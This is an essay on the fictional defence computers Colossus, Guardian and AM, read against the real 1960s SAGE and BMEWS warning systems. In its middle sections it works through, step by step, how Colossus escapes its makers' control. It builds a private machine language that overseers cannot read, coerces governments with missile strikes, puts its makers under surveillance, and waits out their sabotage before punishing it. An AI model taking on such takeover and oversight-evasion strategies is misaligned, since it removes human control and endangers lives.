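# Defence Computers That Seize Control: Colossus, Guardian and Harlan Ellison's AM

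## The three works and the nuclear defences of the 1960s

*Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, is about an American defence computer that commands the country's nuclear missiles, joins with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and rules both countries by threatening to fire. Joseph Sargent's film of the novel followed in 1970. In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the war computers of China, Russia and the United States become one mind, AM, which kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. When these works appeared, the United States already had computers plotting the paths of approaching bombers and missiles. None of those computers had launch authority, the power to decide to fire nuclear weapons.

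### The authors and their works

Dennis Feltham Jones was a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War and lived in Cornwall. He was born in 1917 according to Hachette's *D. F. Jones*, a publisher's note, or in 1918 by other accounts, and died in 1981. Rupert Hart-Davis published Jones's first novel, *Colossus*, in London in 1966, and Jones wrote two sequels, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977). USC's *Colossus*, a University of Southern California essay on the film, presumes that the name honours the Colossus machines that British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used against German ciphers during the war. That may be right, but the British government kept those machines secret into the 1970s, so Jones would have needed inside knowledge, and "colossus" is an obvious enough name for a very big computer.

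Universal Pictures opened Sargent's film in New York in April 1970, from a script by James Bridges. It was first titled *The Forbin Project*, after Charles Forbin, the scientist who designs the computer. The studio restored the novel's title to the front when it reissued the film that August, and the film is still known as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*.

Ellison (1934–2018) was an American who wrote mostly short stories and television scripts. His story "'Repent, Harlequin!' Said the Ticktockman" won a Hugo, an award that members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on each year. Frederik Pohl, the editor of the magazine *If*, then asked him to contribute to an issue of work by Hugo winners. Pohl printed "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" in March 1967, after toning down some of the language and taking out the sex, which later editions restored. The story won a Hugo in 1968. It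 is about 6,500 words long, and Ellison gave conflicting accounts of how long it took him to write, a single night in one and a year and a half in the other.

### Deterrence and the half-hour

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer terribly in return. For it to work, enough of a country's weapons have to survive a first strike to hit back, and the enemy has to believe that somebody will give the order. Deterrence is therefore weak if an attack could destroy a country's bombers on the runway, or kill its leaders in the capital, before anyone had decided how to respond.

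Missiles made this much harder because they left far less time to respond. A bomber needed hours to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. Planners estimated that an intercontinental missile would take 33 to 46 minutes, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history. A radar in the far north could detect the missile only once it had climbed into view, so the planners expected at least 15 minutes between warning and impact, and at most 37.

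Fifteen minutes was still enough time for interceptors and bombers to take off and scatter, for civilians to take cover, and for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, to begin its retaliation. Ray's history also explains that early warning, the system of radars and computers that detects a missile attack, was supposed to help prevent one, because Soviet planners had less reason to attack if they knew the bombers would escape.

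Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues point out in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon, that SAC could also send its bombers up on a doubtful warning and call them back if the warning proved false. In the early 1960s SAC kept half its bombers ready to leave within fifteen minutes, but the force was shifting towards missiles, which could not be recalled after launch.

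The leaders who had to make that decision would have known very little. Wainstein and colleagues describe exercises in the 1960s which showed that leaders would know, at best, that a fairly large number of warheads was on its way, roughly when and where they would land, and perhaps which country had sent them. On this basis they were meant to choose among quite fine options, such as whether to spare Moscow or whether to strike China as well. A machine that could take in everything at once and was unaffected by fear would have had an understandable appeal, and this is more or less what the president in Jones's novel believes he has.

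### SAGE: a computer with officers in the loop

The first major computer system that the United States built to defend against nuclear attack was designed to counter bombers. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visited an air-defence radar station. He was appalled to find wartime equipment and radars so widely spaced that a low-flying aircraft could slip between them. Valley's committee proposed a much denser network of radars that would send their signals over telephone lines to a central digital computer, which would combine them into a continuously updated picture of the airspace. The computer manufacturers he telephoned dismissed him as a crackpot, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT founded to do the work.

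The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Officers ran the defence of each region from a building called a direction centre, the first of which went into service in New Jersey on 1 July 1958. Lincoln Laboratory counts 24 centres at full deployment in 1963, while Wainstein and colleagues date the completion of the basic system to December 1961. Each centre had a 250-ton IBM computer with 49,000 vacuum tubes, built as two machines so that one could take over if the other failed.

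An Air Force publicity film of the period, whose script survives in The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), shows an interception step by step. Radars pick up an aircraft, and the computer turns their reports into a track on a screen. Operators decide whether the track is hostile. A senior officer passes it to a weapons director, who decides to send fighters and gives the job to an intercept director. The computer then calculates the course to the target, transmits guidance to the fighters and afterwards brings them home.

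So SAGE steered weapons as well as informing people, but it could not launch them. In a lecture transcribed in the same publication, given by two SAGE engineers and the historian Paul Edwards, somebody in the audience asked whether the system could launch without human intervention. Les Earnest, who had worked on its weapons, said no, because it always took two levels of officers, one to designate the target and another to launch. Edwards added that the designers had contemplated automatic launch.

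Earnest also described how a machine could come close to acting without authority. SAGE controlled the Bomarc, an unmanned anti-aircraft missile, and he led the team that had to certify it for a nuclear warhead. The rule was that a launch should take at least two berserk people. Each launch site had a main telephone line from the computer and a spare, and a box at the site switched to the spare if the main line went bad. The team discovered that if the spare was bad too, the box amplified the noise on it into a stream of random digits. One of Earnest's colleagues calculated that a valid firing command would appear in that stream after a little over two minutes. The missile also needed a direction, a speed and an altitude before it would fly. Noise was very unlikely to supply all three in time, so the missile would only rise on its launcher and then abort. Earnest said that one did this in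 the suburbs of Washington two weeks after he reported the problem. The fix was to make the box shut down if the second line was also bad.

Earnest thought SAGE was a fraud from his first week, when he asked a colleague what they did if the enemy jammed the radars and was told that they shut down. Edwards concluded that SAGE probably would not have worked in a war and that many of its tests had been fudged, but that it left behind a lasting belief in a technological solution to nuclear war. Jones takes that belief to its conclusion in his novel.

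The Soviet Union seems to have had no system like SAGE, so Guardian probably reflected American fears more than Soviet engineering. Earnest recalled Air force intelligence claiming that the Soviets were building a similar system, but it never appeared, and he attributed the claim to propaganda. Edwards had found only one source on the subject, which gave him the impression that Soviet air defence was extremely decentralised, with everybody shooting at whatever came in.

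### The Moon alarm of October 1960

SAGE could not defend against missiles, and according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, missiles had replaced aircraft as the main threat by 1963. The Air Force had proposed a chain of missile-warning radars in 1955 but shelved it when the estimate came to $1.3 billion. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and within weeks the plan was revived as the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Its three stations were at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in Yorkshire.

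Thule came first, with antennas that were each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each antenna swept two flat fans of radar pulses across the sky, one tilted 3.5 degrees above the horizontal and the other 7 degrees. A rising missile would pass through the lower fan and then the upper. Once its engine stops, a missile follows a fixed arc, so a computer can work out the rest of its flight from a few exact positions. The planners expected to predict the point of impact to within 300 miles. The results went to the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, and from there to SAC and the Pentagon. The machine's part ended with displaying where the missiles had come from, where they would land and how many minutes remained.

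On 5 October 1960, days after the Thule radar began operating, the display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest level. The radar had detected the Moon rising over the horizon. A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. From 3,000 miles away, about as far as BMEWS could detect a missile, an echo takes roughly three hundredths of a second. The Moon's echo took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, and the equipment could not tell that the echo came from an earlier one, so the Moon registered as something much nearer.

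Accounts differ on how close a call it was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) reports that the warning indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways, until an engineer woken in New Jersey realised what the radar must have hit. Ray's account is much calmer and gives no such percentage. The computer had raised the alarm but predicted no points of impact, which a real attack would have produced, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues agree, and add that SAC did the same. These two official versions deserve more trust here because, although official histories can be expected to sound calm, both began as classified documents, with no public to reassure.

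Orbiting satellite debris and vehicles driving near the antennas set off further alarms over the following months, and the engineers dealt with each in turn.

### Lines between capitals and between computers

American and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, giving their governments a direct link before any of their computers had one. The line ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, and people at each end exchanged typed messages by teletype. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

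Distant computers were also already being linked by 1966. SAGE's direction centres had been exchanging data since the late 1950s, and according to IBM the finished network used 25,000 telephone lines. The engineers had trouble even though these machines shared one design and were under one command. Earnest remembered two contractors who built the transmitter and the receiver for SAGE's radio link to fighters. They agreed on the number of digits in each message but never settled which end of a number to send first, so one of them had to redesign his equipment. Colossus and Guardian communicate with less trouble, although they have rival builders and no common specification.

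The first connection on ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded research network from which the internet grew, linked computers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Stanford Research Institute in October 1969. Jones had published his novel three years earlier, and Sargent's film reached cinemas about five months after the connection.

### Earlier stories of automated defence

Writers before Jones and Ellison had also imagined handing large decisions to machines. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers run the world's economy and secretly arrange setbacks for the people who oppose them, having judged that humanity is better off in their care. In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), an equipment fault sends American bombers to attack Moscow. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has a "doomsday machine" that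 will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country, and nobody can switch it off.

Kubrick's doomsday machine does exactly what its builders set it to do, and the equipment in *Fail-Safe* malfunctions. Neither has purposes of its own. Asimov's computers have fairly benevolent purposes but no bombs. Jones gave his computer both bombs and purposes of its own, and Ellison did the same a year later.

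## How Colossus and Guardian take control

The American government hands Colossus its missiles at the start of the story, so the computer never has to seize them. Colossus then gains the other things it needs to rule: an ally with a second arsenal, the means to see and speak, people who carry out its orders, and finally control over the world's broadcasting. Sargent's film keeps the main order of events in Jones's novel but changes many details, including who dies and how the story ends.

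### The sealed mountain

In the novel's opening pages, which BingeBooks reprints, Charles Forbin arrives at the White House to report that Colossus is ready. The President asks for a formal assurance that the machine meets its specification, and Forbin, who has spent twelve years on it, gives one. He then starts to worry aloud, reminding the President of an insecticide that killed the insects that ate red mites but not the mites themselves, which thrived until the army had to clear thousands of acres with flame-throwers. The country recovered because it could withdraw the insecticide. With Colossus, Forbin says, "there is no way of walking back", and he adds that this is the whole point of the project. The President, who longs to be rid of his responsibility for millions of lives, dictates an order to activate the machine in two days.

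The handover is designed so that no person can later take the authority back. Kirkus Reviews (1967) highlighted the novel's claim that no human being can touch Colossus, let alone turn it off. In the opening chapter, its makers also rely on Colossus's own assessment that it works before anyone gives it control of a missile. Forbin's team had run out of faults to find, and researchers concluded that Colossus could do the final inspection better than they could. Colossus examined itself for three days and nights, and declared itself satisfied about an hour before Forbin spoke to the President.

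In Sargent's film, Forbin walks alone through the finished machine, which fills a mountain in the Rockies, and leaves by a drawbridge over a deep moat. He then seals the site with a hand-held remote control, which draws back the bridge, closes the door and floods the moat with deadly radiation. The machine has its own nuclear reactor, so nobody outside can cut off its power.

*Routing Board* (2019), an essay on the film's screens and controls, asks why Forbin never tries the remote control again and why the army never besieges the mountain. The missiles probably explain why there is no siege, since Colossus could respond to one by destroying a city. It is harder to explain why Forbin never tries the remote control again, unless the builders designed it to work only once.

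On its first day Colossus can listen almost anywhere but can do very little. Forbin tells reporters that it has over 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices, which pick up radio, television, microwave and satellite traffic from around the world. It can fire American missiles. It cannot aim them, according to *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, another essay from the same website, so each missile presumably flies to a target people chose beforehand. Colossus has no voice, cannot see into a room, and depends on people to build, carry and mend things.

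In a speech that *Overview* (2019) transcribes from the film, the President assures viewers that Colossus cannot act unless there is a threat. But he has just explained that Colossus decides for itself whether an attack is coming, so this apparent limit on its launch authority depends on its judgement and its willingness to be bound.

### The unprompted warning

Within minutes of its activation, Colossus sends an unprompted message saying that there is another system ("another machine" in the novel). In the film it also gives the other system's coordinates. Forbin has just told a televised press conference that Colossus cannot initiate new thought, and he suspects a fault or a prank by one of his programmers. The CIA had noticed a large Soviet defence project but did not know what it was. The President asks the Soviet ambassador, who confirms that his country has a machine, Guardian, which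 is about to start work. The President is then sure that there is a Soviet spy among Forbin's staff.

Forbin flies to the programming office in California to look for the fault. *Colossus and the Singularity* (Fehlinger, 2001) transcribes much of the dialogue that follows. Forbin's staff run a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds of processor time. Colossus finishes it in 6.45 seconds, at least 170 times as fast as they expected. Forbin tells the President that the increase is about 200-fold.

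In a remarkably relaxed report, he says that everything is working as it should except the part of the computer that simulates human learning, and he has no complaints about that part as long as it sticks to its assigned problems. Fehlinger thinks this comes close to lying to the President, but he could equally be proud of having built something better than he meant to. The defence secretary calls the warning a bonus.

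Colossus gains credibility at this step, though no new power. It has told the government something true and important that the government's own spies had missed, which makes the request in its next message much easier to grant.

### The request for the link

That message is an order to connect Colossus to the other system. In the film, it reaches the programmers while they are still running their tests. They accuse each other of practical jokes, then ignore it. When nothing happens for half an hour, everyone laughs with relief, and one of them remarks that they are still boss. Colossus had not yet attached any penalty to a refusal, so the half hour was poor evidence for their conclusion that it would tolerate disobedience.

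Forbin then recommends setting up the link exactly as Colossus asks, telling the President that they will learn a lot about the Soviet system. In the novel he also thinks the request fits Colossus's job of defending the country, which is reasonable, since a defence computer has good reason to study an enemy's. Guardian asks its own makers for the same thing. TCM's *The Forbin Project* mentions that both sides took precautions to protect confidential material before they agreed.

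Each government therefore expects to be the one spying. Neither seems to have considered that the computers might gain more from each other than from the people listening in.

### From multiplication tables to a private language

Colossus begins by sending Guardian the multiplication table. This is a sensible start because the two machines, built in secret by rival countries, share no code or human language, but both must be able to multiply. Colossus can use facts Guardian already knows to establish what each symbol means, then use those symbols to express things Guardian may not know.

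Grauber, the head of the CIA, telephones to ask whether this is Forbin's idea of a colossal joke. In *Mathematics Goes to the Movies*, Polster and Ross transcribe the scene, about 27 minutes into the film. In less than an hour Colossus moves on to calculus, and a little later to mathematics that Forbin cannot follow. Forbin tells the President that the printout contains a new statement about gravitation and a confirmation of a theory of the expanding universe.

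In Fehlinger's description of the screens, Guardian starts to reply while Colossus is still sending, and the reply begins the same way as Colossus's message. Colossus slows down until Guardian catches up. The two then run through the same formulas in step, until the mathematics stops abruptly and Colossus announces that they have developed an "intersystem language". From then on, the screens flash dense blocks of text that nobody in the room can read.

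*Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* criticises the film for mostly talking about the machine's intelligence and seldom demonstrating it. The criticism is fair. As Fehlinger points out, most of the formulas that audiences could see were school trigonometry and first-year integrals, and the only evidence for anything more advanced is Forbin's word. But the plot works even if Colossus is wrong about gravitation, because the humans lose track of it once it writes faster than they can read, in a language they do not know.

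When a colleague says that the printout is beyond any human being, Forbin disagrees, because they can go back and analyse it all in detail. He overlooks how long that would take. With a complete record of the conversation, the humans might understand in a few years what the machines discussed that afternoon, but by then it would be too late to stop the conversation because of anything in it.

The largest single gain of the takeover is that Colossus can now plan with Guardian, which commands the other arsenal, in front of both governments without either knowing what it intends. At the start of the day, Colossus had one arsenal and could consult only its programmers.

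### The cut and the missiles

The President and the Soviet leader agree to disconnect the machines, fearing that the machines are giving away military secrets. Forbin and Guardian's designer (Kupri in the novel, Kuprin in the film) both object. Kuprin warns that cutting the connection could be very dangerous. Forbin can only hope that the machines will not be too disappointed.

Colossus starts looking for another way through. On a large map in Washington, arcs light up and go dark as it tries one route after another across a network of about forty points. *Routing Board* objects that the engineers should have cut the lines at the computer itself, since only a few connect to it. This is sound engineering advice, but it makes little difference to the plot because Colossus evidently finds no route and has to demand the link back.

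Cutting the link stops Colossus and Guardian from communicating, but it fails as a countermeasure because each computer still has its missiles. They want the connection back and can use the missiles to force the leaders to restore it.

Both machines threaten action, but the leaders refuse to reconnect them. In the film, Colossus launches a missile at an oil complex at Sayan-Sibirsk in western Siberia while the President is still reprimanding it, and Guardian launches one at an air force base in Texas. The governments have given the machines control of defence as well as attack, so they depend on them to shoot the missiles down. The Americans restore their end of the link in time, and Colossus destroys the missile bound for Texas. The Soviets say they are trying to reconnect Guardian, but they do not manage it before the American warhead destroys the oil complex and the town beside it.

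In the novel, Guardian also fires at Texas, and the machines refuse to intercept either missile until they are linked. Both governments give in soon enough for the machines to destroy the missiles, but the explosions kill thousands. The President's aide dies of fright during the wait.

Accounts of the film differ on how many people die at Sayan-Sibirsk. *Overview* puts the number in the hundreds of thousands, while a review on the website Horror Thriller gives the town a population of 6,000. The smaller figure is much more likely. In its closing broadcast, Colossus says it has had to destroy "thousands of people" to establish control, and it has no reason to understate the number, since the broadcast is meant to frighten.

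Both governments then lie about what happened. The Americans announce that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite for the loss of the town. The lies keep the public calm, but they also help Colossus, because nobody outside a small circle knows there is anything to resist.

### What becomes of Guardian

After the missiles, the two computers act as one. The film's events rule out USC's account, in which Colossus destroys the Soviet machine shortly after their data banks merge and takes both countries' weapons for itself.

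Guardian is still active well after the exchange of data, when it fires the missile at Texas. The one American missile that gets through could not have destroyed Guardian. It hits an oil complex, and Grauber has already told Forbin by telephone that Guardian, though similar in layout to Colossus, "is not concentrated in one area". Later the two machines jointly order Forbin back to the United States. Once Colossus has a voice, it announces that it and Guardian have become one.

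Most other descriptions agree. Fehlinger compares the pair to the two hemispheres of a brain, each absorbed into the whole. TCM says they become a new supercomputer as soon as they are linked, which is perhaps a little early, since they later fire at each other's countries as separate machines. USC's mistake is understandable because the merged machine briefly calls itself Unity but keeps the Colossus name and logo, and Guardian's name is no longer used.

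The computers also merge in the novel. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) describes them linking themselves into a "supermachine" despite the efforts of Forbin's team. Colossus later punishes the Americans with a Soviet missile.

### Rome, and the use of human hands

In the film, Forbin and Kuprin arrange to meet in Rome while they can still talk without a machine listening. Their plan depends on nobody noticing their absence. When Colossus asks to speak to Forbin, his staff stall before telling it the truth. Soviet agents arrive by helicopter and shoot Kuprin on the orders of their government, which the machines have threatened with a missile strike on Moscow.

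In Jones's version, Guardian has agents execute and behead Kupri for "anti-machine activities", and the machines order the deaths of other Guardian scientists they consider redundant. Kuprin is also redundant in the film, because the merged computer needs only one chief designer and keeps the one who knows Colossus.

Fehlinger observes that every act of violence in the film is a reply to some human provocation. Colossus never kills at random, and Kuprin had certainly been plotting, but the claim holds only if "provocation" is defined broadly. The people of Sayan-Sibirsk had provoked nobody; they died because two governments had switched off their own communications line.

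The killing in Rome also shows how Colossus, which has no body, can reach one particular man in a foreign city. Missiles are useless for that, but Colossus can threaten a government with them until it sends someone. From this point Colossus can use any police force or army that answers to a government it can threaten.

### Forbin under watch

Forbin returns to California as a prisoner in his own programming office. Colossus has the staff install cameras and microphones throughout the building and its grounds, and in the missile silos. Forbin uses the new cameras to show Colossus around what he calls his cave. One morning at six, his secretary reads him the day's schedule, which specifies three strips of bacon and one and a half ounces of grape jelly. From nine until one, he is to work on a voice for Colossus, following the computer's exact specifications.

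Colossus could once only listen to signals, but people have built everything it now uses to see into rooms and hold a spoken conversation. It tells Forbin that it needs some human skills, and adds that "this position may change".

Forbin responds with the most successful trick anyone plays on Colossus. He persuades it that he needs privacy with a mistress four nights a week, and his colleague Cleo Markham plays the part so that she can carry messages to the others. Colossus insists that the couple first undress in front of the camera to make sure they bring nothing in. When Forbin says he is as naked as the day he was born, it points out that he was not born with a watch. The light on the bedroom camera then goes off, and as far as anyone can tell, Colossus respects their privacy.

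The trick works in the novel too. According to Dellinger, the machine can't understand human sexual needs, so it has to take Forbin's word for them. But the trick only gives Forbin and Markham a bedroom to talk in. Other people have to carry out their decisions in computer rooms and missile silos, where Colossus has cameras.

### The overload

In the film, two of Forbin's programmers, Fisher and Johnson, try to disable Colossus with a test program they have altered to overload its processors. They feed it in during routine maintenance. The test is a sensible disguise because Colossus has accepted such tests from the same people since its first day.

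The attempt to overload Colossus fails, most likely because the programmers do not know even roughly how much it can handle. Colossus had finished the early diagnostic at least 170 times as fast as its designers predicted, so the programmers had known since the first day that their figures were badly wrong. They also send the overload program to Colossus itself, which can examine it as it arrives.

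Colossus is playing chess with Forbin when it tells him that the two men are to die. A firing squad shoots them outside the building, in view of the cameras. Colossus orders the bodies left there for 24 hours and then cremated, and names the men's replacements. Fehlinger takes the wait and the cremation as simple precautions to make certain the men are dead.

In the film, Forbin gets drunk and says that *Frankenstein* ought to be required reading for all scientists. Jones's novel has a version of this joke near the beginning, before anything has gone wrong. A colleague suggests banning the book for scientists, and Forbin replies that people who are not scientists should have to read it. The film moves the line so that it comes after two of Forbin's colleagues have died, and he applies it to himself.

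### The fake triggers

The more promising plan is to disarm the weapons and leave the computer alone. Colossus rules by threatening to fire its missiles, so it could no longer enforce its orders if the warheads could not explode. In the film, the two governments intend to replace the triggers with fakes that Colossus cannot detect, working on each missile as it comes up for routine maintenance, which would take three years in all. In the novel, Forbin and Kupri devise a similar scheme.

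Colossus then appears to make the job much easier by ordering both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. It cannot turn the missiles itself, so crews must do it by hand at the silos, which gives them an excuse to open one weapon after another. Forbin and his colleagues celebrate. The work begins, and Colossus gives no sign of noticing.

Colossus has been watching the sabotage all along. It reveals this during its broadcast to the world and detonates two missiles in their silos, one in each country. The American explosion kills Grauber. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* criticises this deception as bad design, since people can hardly deal with a system that lets them believe they have beaten it. But the deception is an effective way of keeping power. Because Colossus waits instead of stopping the first crew at the first silo, it can punish the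 plot in front of everybody rather than just a few officials.

Even without the cameras, the plan was weak because it had to stay secret until nearly all the missiles were disarmed. If Colossus discovered the plan halfway through, it would still have half its missiles, far more than it needed to destroy Moscow or Washington. If Colossus had only a 1 percent chance of noticing each replacement, independently of the others, the chance of replacing 300 triggers unnoticed would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

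The punishment is far worse in Jones's novel. While Forbin is arguing with Colossus about its plans for humanity, he learns of an explosion at an American silo. Colossus has detonated a warhead that the crew had tampered with. It then destroys Los Angeles. Forbin begs Colossus to kill him, but it refuses.

### The broadcast and the last word

Shortly before the broadcast in the film, every graphic device in the programming office starts producing drawings of an enormous new computer. Colossus wants it built inside the island of Crete, which will take five and a half years. Half a million people live there, and when Forbin asks how he is supposed to move them, Colossus replies that if humans cannot solve the problem, it can. It also requires every commercial radio and television transmitter in the world to be connected to its communications system by ten on Friday morning.

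In the broadcast, Colossus offers humanity peace in exchange for obedience. Since Sayan-Sibirsk, it has relied on frightened governments to pass on its orders and conceal their source. It now drops that arrangement. It can threaten everybody directly, and it has just shown that the threat is real.

Kulon, in *Colossus The Forbiin Project*, attributes many of the film's changes to the special effects budget and a wish to bring the story closer to audiences of the early 1970s. The budget would explain why Los Angeles survives in the film. The second reason fits the date of the first novel, which must be set around 2000, most probably in the 1990s. In its opening chapter, the President tells Forbin, who is in his early fifties, that Truman was in office when Forbin was in nappies. Dellinger places the trilogy in the late twenty-second century, which therefore cannot be right for this novel.

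| | Novel (1966) | Film (1970) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The United States of North America, probably in the 1990s | The United States, close to the film's own time |
| First warning | "another machine" | "another system" |
| First missiles | The machines intercept both, but the explosions kill thousands | One destroys a Soviet oil complex and town; Colossus intercepts the other |
| Guardian's designer | Kupri, whom Soviet agents behead | Kuprin, whom Soviet agents shoot in Rome |
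| Punishment for tampering with warheads | An explosion in an American silo, then the destruction of Los Angeles | An explosion in one silo in each country |
| Site of the next computer | Isle of Wight | Crete |
| Forbin's last word | "Never?" | "Never!" |

The change to the last word is the smallest of these and probably matters most. In both the novel and the film, Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and he answers "Never!" The film ends there, with Forbin beaten but still defiant. Jones's novel repeats the word with a question mark, when Forbin no longer seems sure.

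## How AM arises and why it kills

Jones takes most of a novel to bring Colossus to power, but Ellison covers AM's rise in about 110 words, which one captive recites to another beside a fire in a cavern inside AM. The machine runs through the whole planet, and the five captives have been inside it for 109 years. The recital contains nearly all that readers learn about AM's origin, but its motive is explained almost entirely by the narrator, Ted, whose mental state makes him an unreliable judge.

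### Gorrister's history

Gorrister, a captive who was once a peace marcher, tells the history to Benny, once a brilliant theorist. AM has given Benny the face and habits of an ape and has just blinded him for trying to climb out. Ted says Gorrister has told the history a thousand times. When Gorrister skips the opening, Benny beats on the floor until Gorrister goes back to the beginning.

In Gorrister's account, the Cold War turns into a third world war that keeps going. It becomes so complex that "they needed the computers to handle it". China, Russia and the United States sink shafts and each build a machine, and they keep adding parts until the machinery honeycombs the Earth. One day AM wakes up and knows who it is. It links itself up and starts "feeding all the killing data" until everybody is dead except the five people it brings underground.

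Gorrister doesn't explain what it means for AM to feed the "killing data". Most likely AM sends out targets and orders to attack, as the war computers had been doing, but now against everyone. Gorrister doesn't name the weapons either, although Ted describes the Earth's surface as "blasted" and empty. Unlike Colossus, AM doesn't need threats to take power, because the machines are already running the war.

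Ellison never shows anyone debating the handover or worrying about it as Forbin does. Gorrister covers the decision in half a sentence. At the end, Ted suggests that people made AM because their time was "badly spent" and they must have known unconsciously that it could do better. By then he has been alone for what may be hundreds of years, so this is more a bitter guess than testimony. But it resembles the reading that the critic Joann Cobb published in 1983. According to *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, a 2002 Gale Group study guide, Cobb took the story as a warning about people surrendering their purpose and freedom.

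The history is thin partly because Gorrister, according to Ted, tries to tell it more briefly each time. Gorrister also does not explain how the captives could know what happened inside the machines on the day AM woke, though AM may well have told them.

### What the letters stand for

Gorrister explains the name just before he tells the machine's history. The letters first stood for Allied Mastercomputer and then for Adaptive Manipulator. After the machine became sentient and linked itself up, people called it an Aggressive Menace, "but by then it was too late". Finally it called itself AM, as in "I am". Gorrister quotes *cogito ergo sum* ("I think, therefore I am"), Descartes's argument that he could not doubt his existence while he was thinking.

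AM's changes of name contain some history that Gorrister leaves out of his main account. An Allied Mastercomputer is military equipment with an owner. An Adaptive Manipulator sounds like a machine that has begun to adjust its own methods, and its owners were apparently content with that. The nickname Aggressive Menace implies that people had time between AM's waking and their deaths to see the danger and name it, whereas in the main account AM wakes, links and kills without a pause.

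English initials are odd for a Chinese and a Russian computer, and "Allied" sounds like the name of one side's machine. Gorrister may be using one label for all three when he talks of "the Chinese AM and the Russian AM and the Yankee AM". This loose use of the name probably caused much of the later disagreement about how the machines merged.

### Which machine woke first

The text that Pohl printed in *If* doesn't identify which machine woke first. Gorrister uses "AM" for each national computer and for the combined machine, so when he says that AM woke up, he could mean one of the three or all of them. But in both his explanation of the name and his account of the history, AM becomes conscious before it links itself.

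Critics and reviewers have filled the gap in different ways. In Ower's *Manacle-Forged Minds* (1974), all three networks become conscious, merge and destroy the human race. The Gale guide has the computers link up first, and the combined machine then becomes conscious because joining has magnified its power to think. In Maher's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (2021), a history of the computer game based on the story, the American computer becomes conscious and merges with its rivals. Other popular summaries have the American machine absorb the other two.

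Of these, only the guide's version contradicts Gorrister, who says AM woke after a long period in which people kept adding parts. The mistake is attractive because it gives a reason for the waking. Ower's version fits the text, though it requires three awakenings and Gorrister describes one. The American version fits too, but nothing in the story supports it over a Chinese or Russian one.

Cyberdreams' *I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream User Manual* (1995), for the game Ellison helped to design, describes a merger quite different from the American version. The three powers build their computers in secret between 1945 and 1989, the Chinese one five miles under Manchuria, the Russian 6.3 miles under the Urals and the American 5.6 miles under the Rockies. People feed them everything known about the human race, including every war it has fought. The machines learn to rebuild themselves and grow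 until they sense one another. They begin to speak, then unite as the three "lobes" of a single brain, without any of them absorbing the others.

But the game's manual gives the name Allied Mastercomputer, or AM, only to the American computer. A reader who then meets a world-ruling machine called AM could easily conclude that the American one took over. In the game's plot, the Russian and Chinese computers survive inside AM as separate characters under its control. They help the captives against it, and in one possible ending they replace it. This makes AM look very much like the American machine. The story that the American computer absorbed the other two most likely grew out of the game, and people then read it back into the original.

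Ellison's later description is closer to the manual. In a telephone interview with Toperzer (2013), *Interview with Harlan Ellison*, he spoke of AM linking up "its three main parts", the Russian, Chinese and American computers, and did not describe any of them as leading the others.

| Account | What wakes | How the machines join |
|---|---|---|
| Ellison's story in *If* | "AM", with no country given | AM links itself up after waking |
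| Ower | All three networks | They amalgamate after waking |
| Cyberdreams | The three machines, with no order given | They sense one another, speak and unite |
| The Gale guide | The combined machine | They link up before waking |
| Maher | The American machine | It merges with its rivals after waking |

The game is weak evidence for what Ellison had in mind in 1967. He voiced AM and worked out the main ideas with a young writer, David Sears, but the producer, David Mullich, estimated that Ellison wrote only about a fifth of the dialogue. Mullich told Maher that he had written half himself.

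The manual also changes how the world ends. In the story, AM wakes during a war that people started, but in the manual AM starts the world war itself, decades after its makers believe they have shut it down. The Russians stop because they have run out of money, and the American government orders the CIA to seal the complex under concrete and destroy its inputs. AM has already tunnelled between its three parts and only pretends to be dead. The game therefore includes an attempt by people to take back their authority, which the story lacks, and AM defeats it with the same patience Colossus shows over the fake triggers. The war lasts a few days and kills everything on the surface, including the plankton.

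### A mind with nothing to do

AM states its feelings most directly about halfway through the story, when it enters Ted's mind as a steel pillar with neon lettering. It tells him that it contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that the word "hate" written on every tiny stretch of them would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans at that instant.

AM describes how much it hates people in this speech, but Ted explains why straight afterwards. People had given AM sentience by accident and had left it nothing to do with its mind. It could not wander, wonder or belong, and in Ted's words, "He could merely be." In its rage it killed almost everyone, then found that it was just as trapped as before. So it kept five people to punish for ever. Ted does not expect the punishment to make AM any less angry, only to keep it amused and in practice.

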